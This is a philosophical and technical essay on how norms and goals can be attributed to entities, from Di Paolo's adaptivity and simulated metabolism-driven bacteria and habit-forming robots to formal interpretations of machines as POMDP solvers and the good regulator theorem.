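A bacterium that runs short of food usually responds before it dies. If its only norm is to exist, the response makes no difference by that norm until the bacterium survives or dies. In 2005, Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed that an entity's norms depend on how it regulates itself. Later work extended the idea from metabolism to habits, which may have norms that conflict with survival.

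### Acting before the limit

Di Paolo started from autopoiesis, whose all-or-nothing norm does not rank an entity's living states. A self-producing network may be *robust*, meaning it can absorb some disturbances without doing anything about them. But robustness only determines how much disturbance the network can withstand.

Suppose two cells each have 20 units of stored energy, and a cell dies when its store is empty. One cell's store is falling by 2 units a minute and the other's is rising by 2. The cells are doing equally well by the standard of self-production, since both are alive, although the first will die in ten minutes if nothing changes.

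Di Paolo calls a system *adaptive* if it can, in some circumstances, regulate its states and its relation to the environment when it gets close enough to the limit of its viability. This regulation has two parts:

1. The system distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the limit from tendencies that lead away from it, and acts on them accordingly.
2. As a result, tendencies of the first kind turn into tendencies of the second kind, or at least move closer to them.

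A cell that swims when its store is low and falling, and stops when the store rises, is adaptive if swimming tends to bring it to food. A cell with a store of 200 units that never responds to anything is robust but not adaptive. It would last 100 minutes without food, possibly longer than the swimmer, so we can't measure adaptivity by how long an entity lasts.

If survival is the norm, an entity can fail only once. Adaptivity removes this difficulty. The swimming cell can start too late, or mistake a rising store for a falling one, and still survive to do better next time. These failures can also be more or less severe. But adaptivity does not rank all of the cell's options. Two cells with nearly full stores may both be too far from the limit for the definition to compare them. Adaptivity also does not settle the choice between a safe place and a risky one, since a cell that always chose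 either could be adaptive.

The definition of adaptivity requires sensing and acting together, because the cell has to detect which way its store is moving and change its behaviour in response. It also offers a way to separate sensing from being pushed without circularity, because the limit comes from the organisation that keeps the cell alive rather than from a prior list of its perceptions or actions. A difference in the environment then matters to the cell if the cell's response depends on how that difference bears on the limit. The underlying norm is still survival, though, and adaptivity only applies it earlier.

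It is also unclear whether "distinguishing a tendency" is more than an observer's description. A marble in a bowl rolls back whichever way we push it, and we could say it detects and counters the push. Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008), in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, discuss a similar case, a tree that bends in the wind and springs back. They cite Howard Pattee's view that the tree merely follows physical laws, whereas an autonomous system has internal constraints that can direct its processes one way or another.

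We can look for such a constraint by trying to remove it. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) cites Julius Adler's 1969 evidence that some mutant bacteria no longer swim towards certain chemicals but can still metabolise them. The control of swimming is therefore partly separate from the metabolism it serves. In the marble's case, the only thing we could remove is the shape of the bowl, which is the whole reason the marble is stable.

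This makes regulation a fact about the mechanism, not just about the observer. But a thermostat passes the same test, since we can cut the wire to the boiler and leave the rest of the heating system intact. The test shows that something regulates the temperature, but not whose norm the regulation serves.

### Activity that maintains its own conditions

On the *organizational account*, a norm comes from what an activity does for the system that performs it. Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich's 2017 version relies on constraint closure, in which an organism's parts help to rebuild one another, so the organism's activity helps cause its own continued existence. They treat that existence as the goal of the activity and the conditions it requires as the organism's norms. A thermostat's activity does not maintain the thermostat in this way, so its target remains the user's.

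Barandiaran and colleagues add that organisms are *precarious*, meaning that they would fall apart if their activity stopped. In their view, this is why there is something an organism ought to do, whatever it actually does. Moreno and colleagues find a thermodynamic version of the same circle in the work of Stuart Kauffman. Energy does useful work only if something channels its release, and building the channels takes work. A system that both channels energy and builds the channels can use energy to maintain the structures that let it do more work.

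However, a causal contribution to persistence does not by itself set a standard. Water that freezes in a crack in a rock widens the crack, which then holds more water. The crack contributes to its own growth, but a crack that stays the same size has not failed at anything. Defenders of the account can reply that a crack would continue to exist without this activity and has no parts that rebuild one another. That is a good reason to treat cracks and cells differently, but precariousness only makes it true that the cell will cease to exist unless it does something, not that the cell ought to do it.

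The account does better at explaining why some norms are less arbitrary than others. A cell's ion pumps remove salt, and the cell can go on making pumps only because enough of them work. If a pump lets salt build up, we can call this a malfunction for a reason that does not depend on what anybody wants from the cell. But a broken pump contributes nothing, so if functions consist strictly of present contributions, it no longer has a function to fail at. We could instead assign the function to pumps as a kind, but then we would need a reason to group the broken pump with the working ones.

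We also need to know which system's existence counts. When fingers form in a human embryo, the cells between them dismantle themselves, using machinery that helps form the hand but does not keep those cells alive. The organizational account can explain this by treating the embryo as the relevant system, but then the cells' own persistence no longer sets the norm for everything they do.

Even if the account defines what is good for an entity, this need not be the entity's goal. Warmth is good for the kitten even when only its mother acts to keep it warm. A norm becomes the entity's goal only if the entity regulates its own behaviour by that norm. Barandiaran and colleagues combine these conditions in their final definition of an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself.

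Moreno and colleagues similarly require an agent to act on its surroundings. They distinguish *constitutive* processes, which produce the system, from *interactive* processes, whose function is to control its exchanges with the environment. Their example of an interactive process is a cell actively transporting ions across its membrane. Too many ions inside would draw in water and could burst the cell, so the cell spends energy to move them out against their natural flow. This transport requires an internal chain of reactions, which the constitutive processes must already have produced.

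A candle flame lacks such a chain. After a small puff of air, it gets hotter and restores the upward flow that feeds it, but Moreno and colleagues consider this a reaction rather than a selective action. They also object to theories that treat an organism's effects on its surroundings as by-products of its self-production. An agent may change its surroundings to suit its needs or use them as a tool, and doing so may change what kind of system it is.

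This demand excludes the flame more clearly than it excludes a forest fire, which dries out the vegetation ahead of it and so prepares its own fuel. Excluding the fire too means requiring a part or process whose specific function is to control the interaction. This requirement doesn't specify how separate the control must be from the processes it helps maintain.

### Bacteria steered by their metabolism

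Egbert and colleagues use a model of chemotaxis to test how little separation is enough. *Chemotaxis* is movement that tends to bring an organism towards some chemicals or away from others. Some evidence suggests that bacterial chemotaxis can depend on metabolism. In *Azospirillum brasilense*, for example, blocking the metabolism of one attractant stops the attraction to that chemical only. Biologists had long assumed that chemotaxis was independent of metabolism, because Adler had shown that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use and ignores some that it can.

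In the model, the metabolism itself controls movement, without any special sensors. A simulated bacterium takes in two resources and turns them into a catalyst and waste:

material + energy source → catalyst + waste

The catalyst speeds up this reaction, so it helps produce more of itself. It also breaks down over time and disappears without enough resources. The bacterium swims in a straight line unless it tumbles, which means it stays in place and turns in a random direction. At each step, the probability of tumbling is proportional to the amount of catalyst.

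A well-fed bacterium therefore tumbles so often that it hardly moves. A hungry one wanders at random until it reaches a place where its metabolism can run fast enough. Egbert and colleagues call this strategy *selective stopping*.

They placed 100 bacteria on an even grid in a square 200 units wide and kept the resources constant, so that the bacteria could not use them up. The first experiment also served as the control for the second:

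| Experiment | Surroundings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Food | one source of both resources | the bacteria gather around the source |
| 2. Alternative food | the same source, plus other usable resources everywhere | the bacteria no longer gather around the source |
| 3. Blocked metabolism | two sources of different resources; halfway through, a chemical that makes one of them unusable | the bacteria leave that source but still gather at the other |
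| 4. Poison | resources everywhere; halfway through, a patch of a chemical that blocks metabolism | the bacteria move away from the patch |
| 5. History | food on the right, but a compound needed to use it only in a strip on the left | the food attracts only bacteria that have already picked up the compound |
| 6. Mixed conditions | two resources that increase in different directions, plus a toxin | the bacteria gather where their metabolism runs well, not where either resource is most concentrated |

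Experiments 3 and 5 are the most relevant to norms, because whether the bacteria approach a substance depends on whether they can currently use it. The poison repels them although they have no detector for it. Egbert and colleagues point out that such a bacterium could also respond appropriately to substances that neither it nor its ancestors had met. It could even avoid two substances that are each poisonous alone, but approach them where they occur together and serve as food. A bacterium with a separate detector for each substance would need extra machinery to do this.

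*Behavioral metabolution*, a follow-up by the same researchers, models how behaviour and metabolism can influence each other's evolution. When a bacterium meets a compound that activates a new metabolic pathway, the effect on its metabolism acts as an immediate evaluation of the new situation. A change in metabolism can therefore improve behaviour without a separate change in the mechanism that controls behaviour.

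The original model is an awkward test of adaptivity because Di Paolo's definition refers to tendencies, whereas the model's bacteria respond only to how well their metabolism is currently running. Two bacteria with the same amount of catalyst are equally likely to tumble, even if one's supply is rising and the other's is falling. Egbert and colleagues report that adding one reactant to the network can replace selective stopping with gradient climbing, in which movement depends on whether conditions are improving. That version would be closer to the definition.

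The behaviour also doesn't depend much on the bacteria maintaining themselves. Egbert and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler reaction, whose product did not help to make more of itself, would have captured a large part of the same behaviour. So one could build a bacterium that gathered around food in much the same way, even though the chemical controlling its movement did nothing to keep it going. On the organizational account, only the original would be following a norm of its own, but we could not tell the two apart by watching them move.

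The modellers also supplied several other parts of the system. The simulated metabolism does not produce the bacterium's membrane or swimming machinery, and swimming uses no energy. The researchers set the reaction energies by hand, partly to get the behaviour they wanted to study, and say that the model's sensitivity to these settings still needs testing. They also report where the bacteria ended up, but not how long they lived. The experiments therefore show that metabolism can guide movement, but not that a complete self-producing system guided its movement in order to survive.

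Responding directly to metabolism is not always the best way to stay alive. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found that basic forms of metabolism-based behaviour failed to prolong survival in some situations, and that behaviour based only on the environment failed in others. A simple switch between the two could combine them effectively. This matters for the objection about observers, because a separate sensor can serve a metabolic norm without measuring metabolism. The sensor can also fail by that norm, as when *E. coli* swims towards a chemical it cannot use.

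### Habits that sustain themselves

If norms come from activity that maintains its own conditions, metabolism may not be their only source. Barandiaran and colleagues allowed for norms of other self-sustained forms of life, including psychological and cultural ones. A habit is a simple candidate, since performing it makes repeating it more likely.

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, simulated this with a robot controlled by records of its own past behaviour. Each record stores what the robot's sensors and motors were doing at some moment and how those values were changing. When the robot is in a similar state again, nearby records make its motors change as they did before, and also pull it towards states it already knows. Every record has a weight *w*, which changes over time according to

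dw/dt = −1 + 10 × closeness

where closeness is 1 when the robot is in exactly the recorded state and falls rapidly towards 0 as it moves away. A record therefore loses weight unless the robot keeps coming back. At an exact match it gains 9 units of weight per unit of time, so it breaks even if the robot spends a tenth of its time there and the rest far away. A new record that the robot never revisits for 1,000 time units keeps only about 15% of its initial influence.

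In the main training experiment, the robot had two wheels and two light sensors. For the first 100 time units, another controller drove it either towards a light or away from it. The robot then controlled itself using its records, and every 50 time units the researchers moved it to a random place. It kept approaching or avoiding the light, as it had been trained to do. Both habits continued after unused records would have faded, because performing them kept renewing the records.

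Other robots, which had no training and started with 5,000 randomly generated records, also settled into repeated patterns, such as circling the light along a square path with rounded corners. Some habits kept a robot near the light and others kept it away. Not all of them lasted. One robot turned in tight loops that drifted towards the light until a different set of records began to influence it.

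The robot's body affects which habits can form. According to *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, habits formed in robots with the same kind of sensing, visual or auditory, resembled each other more than they resembled habits formed with the other kind. A habit is therefore more than a set of stored instructions. Egbert and Barandiaran count the records, the robot's body and the behaviour in its environment as parts of the habit, because it would disappear without any one of them.

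None of these robots needs light, or anything else, to keep existing, so if their habits have norms, those norms cannot be metabolic. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* describes habits as a source of non-metabolic norms, which guide a person to act in ways that preserve their existing habits. When several movements would work equally well, people may prefer one because it is familiar and comfortable. Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran developed this approach in their 2017 book *Sensorimotor Life*, in which an agent's norms can come from a network of ways of sensing and moving that support one another.

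Norms from habits would help explain why a climber returns to dangerous mountains. Climbing may be part of a way of life that sustains itself through practice, and we would not have to show that it helps the climber survive. But the same reasoning applies to smoking, which also sustains itself through repetition. Egbert and Barandiaran say that habits can benefit or harm the organism that has them. They cite experiments in which rats short of salt took a familiar route to water instead of the route to the saltiest water. This behavior maintains the rat's habit but leaves its bodily need unmet, so it meets one possible norm and fails the other.

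One could say that smoking is good for the habit even though it is bad for the smoker. This is consistent, but it treats the habit as an entity with its own norms, and the smoker need not be trying to achieve what benefits the habit. Similarly, an infected ant's climbing benefits the fungus inside the ant. It takes a further argument to show that a habit's norm is also the person's.

The most promising reply is that the relevant norm belongs to the person's habits as a whole. Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether a single habit is enough for agency or whether it takes a self-regulating "ecology" of them. Heavy drinking may destroy the routines that hold a family and a job together, and so be bad by the standard of the whole network of habits. But that standard does not always match what is healthy. Someone's friendships, work and daily routine may all depend on drinking, and giving it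 up would then disrupt the whole network.

Di Paolo's complaint about self-production also applies to habits. A habit that merely repeats itself has an all-or-nothing norm, just like a network that merely produces itself. To be adaptive, it would have to respond to signs that it was dying out. The model's robots do return to familiar states after a disturbance, but when records of different habits compete, faded records have less influence, whereas a threatened habit would need them to have more. The robots also add new records where the old ones have become too weak, but they record whatever they are doing there, whether or not it continues the habit. Egbert and Barandiaran say they have not yet studied the adaptivity of habits in detail.

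The light-seeking robots also acquired their habit from a controller that the experimenters wrote. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* argues that researchers should ask why a system generates its own norms, and not only imitate intelligent behaviour under norms imposed from outside. An outside origin does not by itself disqualify a norm, since people learn most of their manners from others. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that some norms originate outside an individual, provided that the individual internalises them and can succeed or fail by them. The robots sustain the behaviour without further instruction, but it is harder to say whether this is enough to internalise a norm, because the experimenters can judge the robots by their distance from the light, while the robots' own rules contain no such measure.

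### Anticipation and changing norms

In *A Matter of Time* (2026), López-Díaz and Gershenson offer a formal alternative to the theories they reject as too permissive, including the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues. That criticism is a little unfair to the definition, which excludes thermostats because they do not produce their own identity or norms. It is a fairer criticism of anyone who treats every stable state as a goal.

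López-Díaz and Gershenson start from a diagram of what produces what in a cell. They use an existing model called an (F, A)-system, in which F stands for the fabrication of components and A for their assembly. The complete diagram has what Pattee calls *semantic closure*, meaning that the symbols in a system help build the machinery that interprets them, as genes help build the machinery that reads genes.

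The structures that control a cell's processes act, decay and get replaced at different speeds, so a cell has to start rebuilding some of them before it needs them. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that a closed organisation of this kind already contains a primitive form of anticipation. They represent it as a network of probabilities in which variables can change at different times and the probabilities depend on the system's context and history.

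Deleting particular relations from the diagram produces weaker kinds of organisation. Some include others and some cannot be compared, so they form a partial order. López-Díaz and Gershenson use this order to relate autonomy, goal-directedness and agency, which they treat as separate conditions. Goal-directedness here means activity that favours a system's continued viability. They add a fourth condition, open-endedness, in which a system can rebuild its means of measuring and acting, as well as the norms that define its future viability.

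The simulated bacteria of Egbert and colleagues respond only to the present state of their metabolism, so they would probably not count as agents in this sense, which requires anticipation. Human habits might be relevant to open-endedness if they can change what a person needs to keep living as they do, but not if they only repeat themselves.

The framework makes it easier to identify which relation a system lacks, and López-Díaz and Gershenson propose experimental signs for several of its conditions. They accept that showing that a real organism works as a diagram depicts requires evidence from interventions on the organism. But they define a part's purpose as its contribution to the continued existence of the organisation that makes the part possible, so the gap between contributing to persistence and meeting a standard remains.

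Open-endedness adds another difficulty, because a system that can change its norms may be hard to distinguish from one that fails to meet them. For example, a cell that stops repairing its outer wall may be failing, or it may be changing into a form that lives without a wall, as some bacteria can. Waiting to see whether the cell survives would often settle the question, but that would make persistence the standard again.

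## Attributing goals by interpreting the entity as a decision-maker

The proposals so far base an entity's goal on whatever keeps the entity, or one of its habits, going. Another approach is to ask whether we can consistently describe the entity as a decision-maker. The goal is then part of that description, so an entity does not have one merely because it persists.

This approach starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*. We take this stance when we predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, without working through its physics. For Dennett, the stance is justified if it improves our predictions. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that we already know how the system works and instead test whether its physical states change as a rational agent's beliefs would.

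### Machines and decision problems

Biehl and Virgo describe the system as a *stochastic Moore machine*, which has internal states, inputs and outputs. The current state determines the output, and the current state and input together determine the probabilities of the next state.

They describe the decisions with a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the world has a state hidden from the decision-maker. The decision-maker takes an action, the hidden state changes, and a signal arrives that may hint at the new state. Each combination of hidden state and action gives a reward, and the decision-maker aims for the largest total reward in the long run, with later rewards counting for less. The standard solution is to keep a belief (a probability for each hidden state), update it by Bayes' rule after every signal, and take the best action given that belief.

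An *interpretation map* ψ connects the two. It assigns to each internal state m a belief ψ(m) about the hidden state. The machine solves the POMDP if two conditions hold:

1. Whenever an input takes the machine from m to m′, Bayes' rule leads from ψ(m) to ψ(m′), given that input and the machine's output at m.
2. The output at m is an optimal action for someone with the belief ψ(m).

Biehl and Virgo propose calling the machine and the POMDP together an agent. The hidden states and rewards exist only in the interpretation, and the machine never receives a reward. The POMDP need not resemble the machine's real surroundings, so the beliefs we attribute to the machine can be consistent but wrong.

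### A machine with two states

Suppose a machine stores its latest input, "left" or "right", as internal state L or R, and then moves in that direction. In the POMDP, food moves to a random side at every step, and a signal then indicates the correct side 90% of the time. Moving to the side with the food earns 1, and moving to the other side earns 0. We interpret state L as the belief that the food is on the left with probability 90%, and state R as the same belief about the right.

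Before each signal, the food is equally likely to be on either side, whatever the machine's state was. The probability that the food is on the left and the signal is "left" is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The probability that the food is on the right and the signal is "left" is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Given a "left" signal, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the food is on the left at 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%, which is the belief we assigned to L. The calculation for "right" is the same with the sides exchanged, so the first condition holds.

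In state L, going left earns 0.9 on average and going right earns 0.1. The machine's movements do not affect where the food goes next, so going left is optimal and the second condition holds too. A bit that copies its environment never acts under Biehl and Polani's definition of action, but on this interpretation it makes the best possible decision at every step.

Biehl and Virgo give a larger example, based on a problem E. J. Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. When m is 0, the machine gives output 1, after which the two hidden states are equally likely. Input 1 has probability 1/5 if the new hidden state is 1 and 3/5 if it is 2, so after input 1, Bayes' rule gives hidden state 1 a probability of 1/4. The machine's own update rule also takes m from 0 to 1/4. The machine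 switches from output 1 to output 2 when m reaches 0.1188. This is optimal only if we treat the rewards listed in the paper as costs to be minimised. Sondik's title suggests this reading, since it refers to discounted costs.

### What the dynamics rule out

Interpretation maps first appeared in an account that covered beliefs but not goals. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, show that when the sets of states and inputs are finite, an interpretation's consistency depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. If every input can take the machine from any state to any other, all its states must stand for the same belief.

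This makes the method very sensitive to noise. Suppose the copying machine makes an error once in a million steps. The input "left" can then leave it in L or in R, but Bayes' rule allows only one belief after that input, so L and R must represent the same belief. The machine still follows the signal almost every time, but we can no longer describe it as learning the food's location from the signal. The same problem would arise in Biehl's noisy two-bit system if we treated one bit as the machine and the other as its input. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that their definition requires exact Bayesian updating. Physical entities are rarely free of noise, so an approximate version would probably be much more useful for them.

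Even when the dynamics allow informative beliefs, they do not determine which ones. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that counts two kinds of input separately, like someone counting heads and tails. We can interpret it as estimating a coin's bias, which could have any value. We can also interpret it as deciding whether the coin lands heads 75% or 25% of the time. If those two possibilities were equally likely at the start, two more heads than tails means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of 75%. Both interpretations are consistent with every transition the machine makes.

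### Many goals for one machine

Adding goals makes the choice wider still. Here are four interpretations of the copying machine, all of which make going left optimal after the input "left":

| Attributed belief after "left" | Attributed goal | Would going right also be optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| The food is on the left (90%) | reach the food | no |
| The food is on the left (60%) | reach the food | no |
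| The food is on the right (90%) | avoid the food | no |
| The food is on the left (90%) | none, since all outcomes earn the same | yes |

The third interpretation reverses both the belief and the goal, which cancel out. The rewards can also vary while the beliefs stay the same. Suppose food on the right is worth five times as much as food on the left. In state L, going left earns 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 on average, and going right earns 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the machine should still go left. Copying remains optimal until food on one side is worth more than nine times as much as food on the other.

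The fourth interpretation works for any machine. If all actions earn the same reward, every output is optimal, so any machine with a consistent belief map solves the problem. Every machine has at least a trivial map, in which all its states stand for the same belief. (Biehl and Virgo's formula pairs each belief with one action, so a machine that gives different outputs under the same belief qualifies only if we allow any optimal action.)

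Requiring the machine's behaviour to be the only optimal one would not rule out trivial goals. For any deterministic machine, the hidden state can be an imaginary copy of the machine that receives the same inputs and follows the same rule. Each internal state of the machine then represents certainty that the copy is in that state. The reward is 1 for the output the machine actually produces in that state and 0 for any other. Under this interpretation, the beliefs update correctly and the behaviour is uniquely optimal, but the goal is just to do what the machine does anyway.

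### Narrowing down the rewards

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* traces the point about constant rewards to Stuart Russell (1998) and to Andrew Ng and Russell (2000), who worked on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer a reward from behaviour. The paper also lists ways to narrow down the candidate rewards. One is to prefer simpler explanations, but the work it cites for this is Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

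A second method, maximum entropy, assumes that behaviour is as random as the goal allows. An agent with a constant reward should choose its outputs at random, so the constant-reward hypothesis gives each of the copying machine's outputs a probability of only 1/2, while the food hypothesis can give them a probability close to 1. MacDermott and colleagues turned this idea into a measure of goal-directedness, which *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* examines. A system is goal-directed towards something to the extent that assuming it optimises for that thing predicts its behaviour well. The score is zero if the system cannot affect the outcome.

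This eliminates constant rewards, but the hypothesis that the machine wants food predicts its behaviour no better than the hypothesis that it wants to avoid food and goes towards it by mistake. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises a related problem about how specific a goal is. A mouse running through a maze may want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and in an ordinary maze all three goals can predict the same path.

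Some entities seem to make mistakes. *E. coli*, for example, swims towards some useless chemicals. We could exclude mistaken beliefs by requiring the attributed model to match the real environment, which inverse reinforcement learning usually takes as known, but we would then have to say that *E. coli* wants these chemicals for their own sake.

We can also experiment by making the signal less reliable. If it is accurate only 60% of the time, copying is optimal only if food on one side is worth at most 1.5 times as much as food on the other. If the machine keeps copying, it would seem not to value food on one side five times as much. But this assumes that its beliefs have adjusted to the less reliable signal. If it still trusts the signal as much as before, its behaviour is still compatible with the higher ratio.

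Dennett's own criterion is how useful it is to explain a system in terms of goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* treats this as one more principle that someone has to choose. That seems right, although some principles are easier to defend than others. For example, someone who wants to predict the copying machine has a good reason to prefer the food reward to a constant reward.

### Interpreting behaviour without looking inside

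In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) attribute beliefs and goals to a system based on its behaviour, without using its internal states. They assume that a theorist knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, or the probability of each response if its responses are random. The theorist looks for a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment with a success signal that the system cannot observe. If the system's behaviour maximises the probability of at least one success, the theorist may attribute to it the beliefs and the goal that this environment represents.

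Every system can be interpreted as pursuing a goal optimally, because any behaviour is optimal when success is impossible. Requiring the behaviour to be the only optimal one does not single out agents either. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that a system's behaviour is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment (an environment with a criterion for success) if and only if the system is deterministic.

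Both halves of the proof are fairly simple. Random behaviour is a mixture of other possible behaviours, and its chance of success is the average of theirs. At least one of them must do as well as the average, so the random behaviour cannot be the only best one. For a deterministic system, the proof uses an environment where success occurs with probability 3/4 at each step until the system deviates from its actual behaviour, and never afterwards. Only a system that never deviates is certain to succeed eventually. One that deviates at its first step succeeds with probability 3/4, and one that first deviates at its second step succeeds with probability 15/16.

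McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour. A falling stone, described as a deterministic system, passes the test, as does a chess program. They doubt that an explanation based on such a testing environment would ever be useful, but their framework does not yet provide a way to rank one interpretation above another. They suspect that limits on memory or computation might help.

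McGregor and colleagues also prove that the attributed beliefs can change over time by a version of Bayes' rule in which the goal affects how the beliefs change. They call this *value-laden filtering*. For example, suppose that a system succeeds at its first step 90% of the time, and that action A would then bring a second success. The other 10% of the time it fails, and only action B can bring success. The system cannot tell which has happened. Since only one success counts, it should choose B, even though A would bring a success more often. To explain this choice, the theorist has to update the system's beliefs as if it had learned that it failed. Ordinary Bayesian updating works if the theorist instead chooses an equivalent environment in which success can occur only once.

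These results can fail for systems with limited memory. In a simple version of the absent-minded driver problem, a driver needs to take the second exit but cannot remember whether they have already passed the first. Always turning off and never turning off both fail. Tossing a fair coin at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best a driver without memory can do. Random behaviour can therefore be uniquely optimal among systems without memory. McGregor and colleagues show that, in their version of the problem, no attributed beliefs update by value-laden filtering.

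### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby titled their 1970 paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", but their theorem covered only some regulators. Researchers in artificial life have since built many controllers that work without any apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a different version in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Whenever an agent regulates successfully, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that update consistently.

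The theorem assumes that time passes in steps and that agent and environment both follow deterministic rules. The observer chooses a *good set*, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. A *regulating set* is a non-empty part of the good set that agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The agent is a *good regulator* if a regulating set exists.

The agent's beliefs are lists of possible environment states, without probabilities. In each of its own states, the agent considers possible exactly the environment states that the regulating set pairs with that agent state. After an action and an input, it may drop the possibilities that the input excludes. It may also forget information and keep a longer list than necessary, but it must keep every possibility that its model and the input still allow.

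Virgo and colleagues prove that the agent is a good regulator with a given good set and regulating set exactly when these beliefs update correctly, at least one agent state has a non-empty list, and every possibility on every list meets the goal. The main step is to show that the combined system never leaves the regulating set exactly when every new environment state is on the agent's new list.

A thermostat shows how this works. Suppose the temperature rises by one degree at each step when the heater is on and falls by one degree when it is off. A sensor then reports whether the temperature is below 20°. If it is, the heater is on for the next step, and otherwise it is off. Let the good set be all combinations with a temperature from 18° to 21°. Two of the possible regulating sets give these beliefs:

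| Regulating set | Possible temperatures when the heater is on | Possible temperatures when the heater is off |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 19° | 20° |
| Largest | 18°, 19°, 20° | 19°, 20°, 21° |

With the largest set, if the heater is on, the temperature one step later must be 19°, 20° or 21°. If the sensor reports a temperature below 20°, only 19° remains, which is on the list for a heater that is on. Otherwise 20° and 21° remain, which are both on the list for a heater that is off. With the smallest set, the same thermostat counts as knowing the exact temperature, even though its sensor only detects whether the temperature is below 20°. The observer therefore still has to choose which beliefs to attribute to the thermostat after fixing its goal.

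Some of these models are trivial. A doorstop that holds a door open has only one state, so its attributed beliefs never change. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs would change much more informatively as evidence eliminates suspects. They think this range explains why some controllers seem to have no model, since their models may be trivial. Allowing trivial models makes the theorem very general, but it also means that having a model in this sense is no sign of intelligence.

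*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, links this kind of interpretation to a related principle in control theory. The earlier paper required the controller to observe its environment fully, which the later theorem does not. But extending the later theorem to random systems is not straightforward, and its definition of regulation treats agent and environment almost symmetrically, so we could equally call the room a good regulator of the thermostat.

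Virgo and colleagues suggest that one could formalise the biological emphasis on self-maintenance by defining the good set as all the states in which the system still exists. Meeting this criterion would establish little, as the glider shows. A glider alone in an empty grid lasts forever, so its configurations there would form a regulating set. If we could describe the glider as a suitable machine, we could interpret it as certain that the grid around it is empty. It would also count as a good regulator of its own existence, although its responses do not favour survival.

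### Turning a pattern into a machine

All these methods start with a system that already has inputs and outputs. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that we may first have to explain how to obtain such a system from a world that has nothing outside it. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) argues that this step can determine whether we find a goal, because the same physical system may or may not show goal-directed behaviour depending on what we define as the agent.

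A persistence criterion can identify a pattern or score a proposed boundary, but it does not define a machine. We would still need to list the entity's possible internal states and specify how each input would change the entity in each state. Biehl and Polani's percepts might serve as inputs, because each percept groups surroundings that affect the entity in the same way. Internal states are harder to define for a moving pattern. As the example of two gliders in one grid showed, no function of the present grid can return the state of "the" glider.

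Another difficulty is that a Moore machine has a next state for every input, but more than 99% of the possible surroundings destroy a glider. We could add a permanent "destroyed" state, but we would then have to assign beliefs and an optimal output to something that no longer exists. Alternatively, we could attribute to the glider a model in which destructive inputs are impossible. The belief updates would be consistent, because Bayes' rule does not restrict beliefs after an event that had been given zero probability, but we would be describing the glider as certain that nothing can destroy it.

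We also have very little behaviour to interpret when a pattern is short-lived. A pattern that lasts ten steps receives only a few of the possible input sequences, whereas the theorist in McGregor and colleagues' account knows how the system would respond to all of them. In the Game of Life, we can restart the grid with different surroundings and see how the pattern responds. But this gives us a family of similar patterns, and we need a rule for which of them count as the same entity under different conditions.

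Once we have a machine, survival is only one of the rewards we could try. A survival reward would be 1 for every step at which the entity exists in the POMDP. If the copying machine needs food to keep running, this reward may fit its behaviour, but so may a reward for reaching food.

### Whether the goal belongs to the entity

Virgo and colleagues hold that an observer must choose where the agent's boundary lies, what the agent is trying to do and how to interpret it as doing that. None of these seems to them inherent to the system. They regard the good set as something the observer imposes, because it concerns what should happen, while the dynamics determine only what does happen.

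An interpretation is consistent only if the system has the right dynamics, which we can test, so the choice of interpretation is not arbitrary. For example, we cannot interpret the copying machine as remembering the signal before last, because its state contains no trace of that signal. Virgo and colleagues accept that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. It is therefore an objective fact that the copying machine solves the food problem, but it is also a fact that it solves the other problems, so we cannot conclude that reaching food is its goal.

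A property can depend on a choice without being any less real. A temperature has different values in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but a simple formula converts one into the other. Similarly, classical theorems about rational preference determine an agent's utilities up to fairly simple transformations. McGregor and colleagues point out that their interpretations do not seem to be related in this way and can be very different in character. For example, no change of scale turns wanting food into wanting to avoid it. This is a good reason to think that attributed goals are less objective than temperatures, at least until someone finds a principled way to exclude most of the interpretations. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still calls for precise definitions of both goals and beliefs.

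López-Díaz and Gershenson would object to the whole approach because they hold that we should not reduce goal-directedness to a target imposed from outside. Their definition ties goals to continued viability, which could be a reason to prefer a good set based on survival. But the good regulator theorem holds for other good sets too, so the argument for preferring this one has to come from biology or philosophy.

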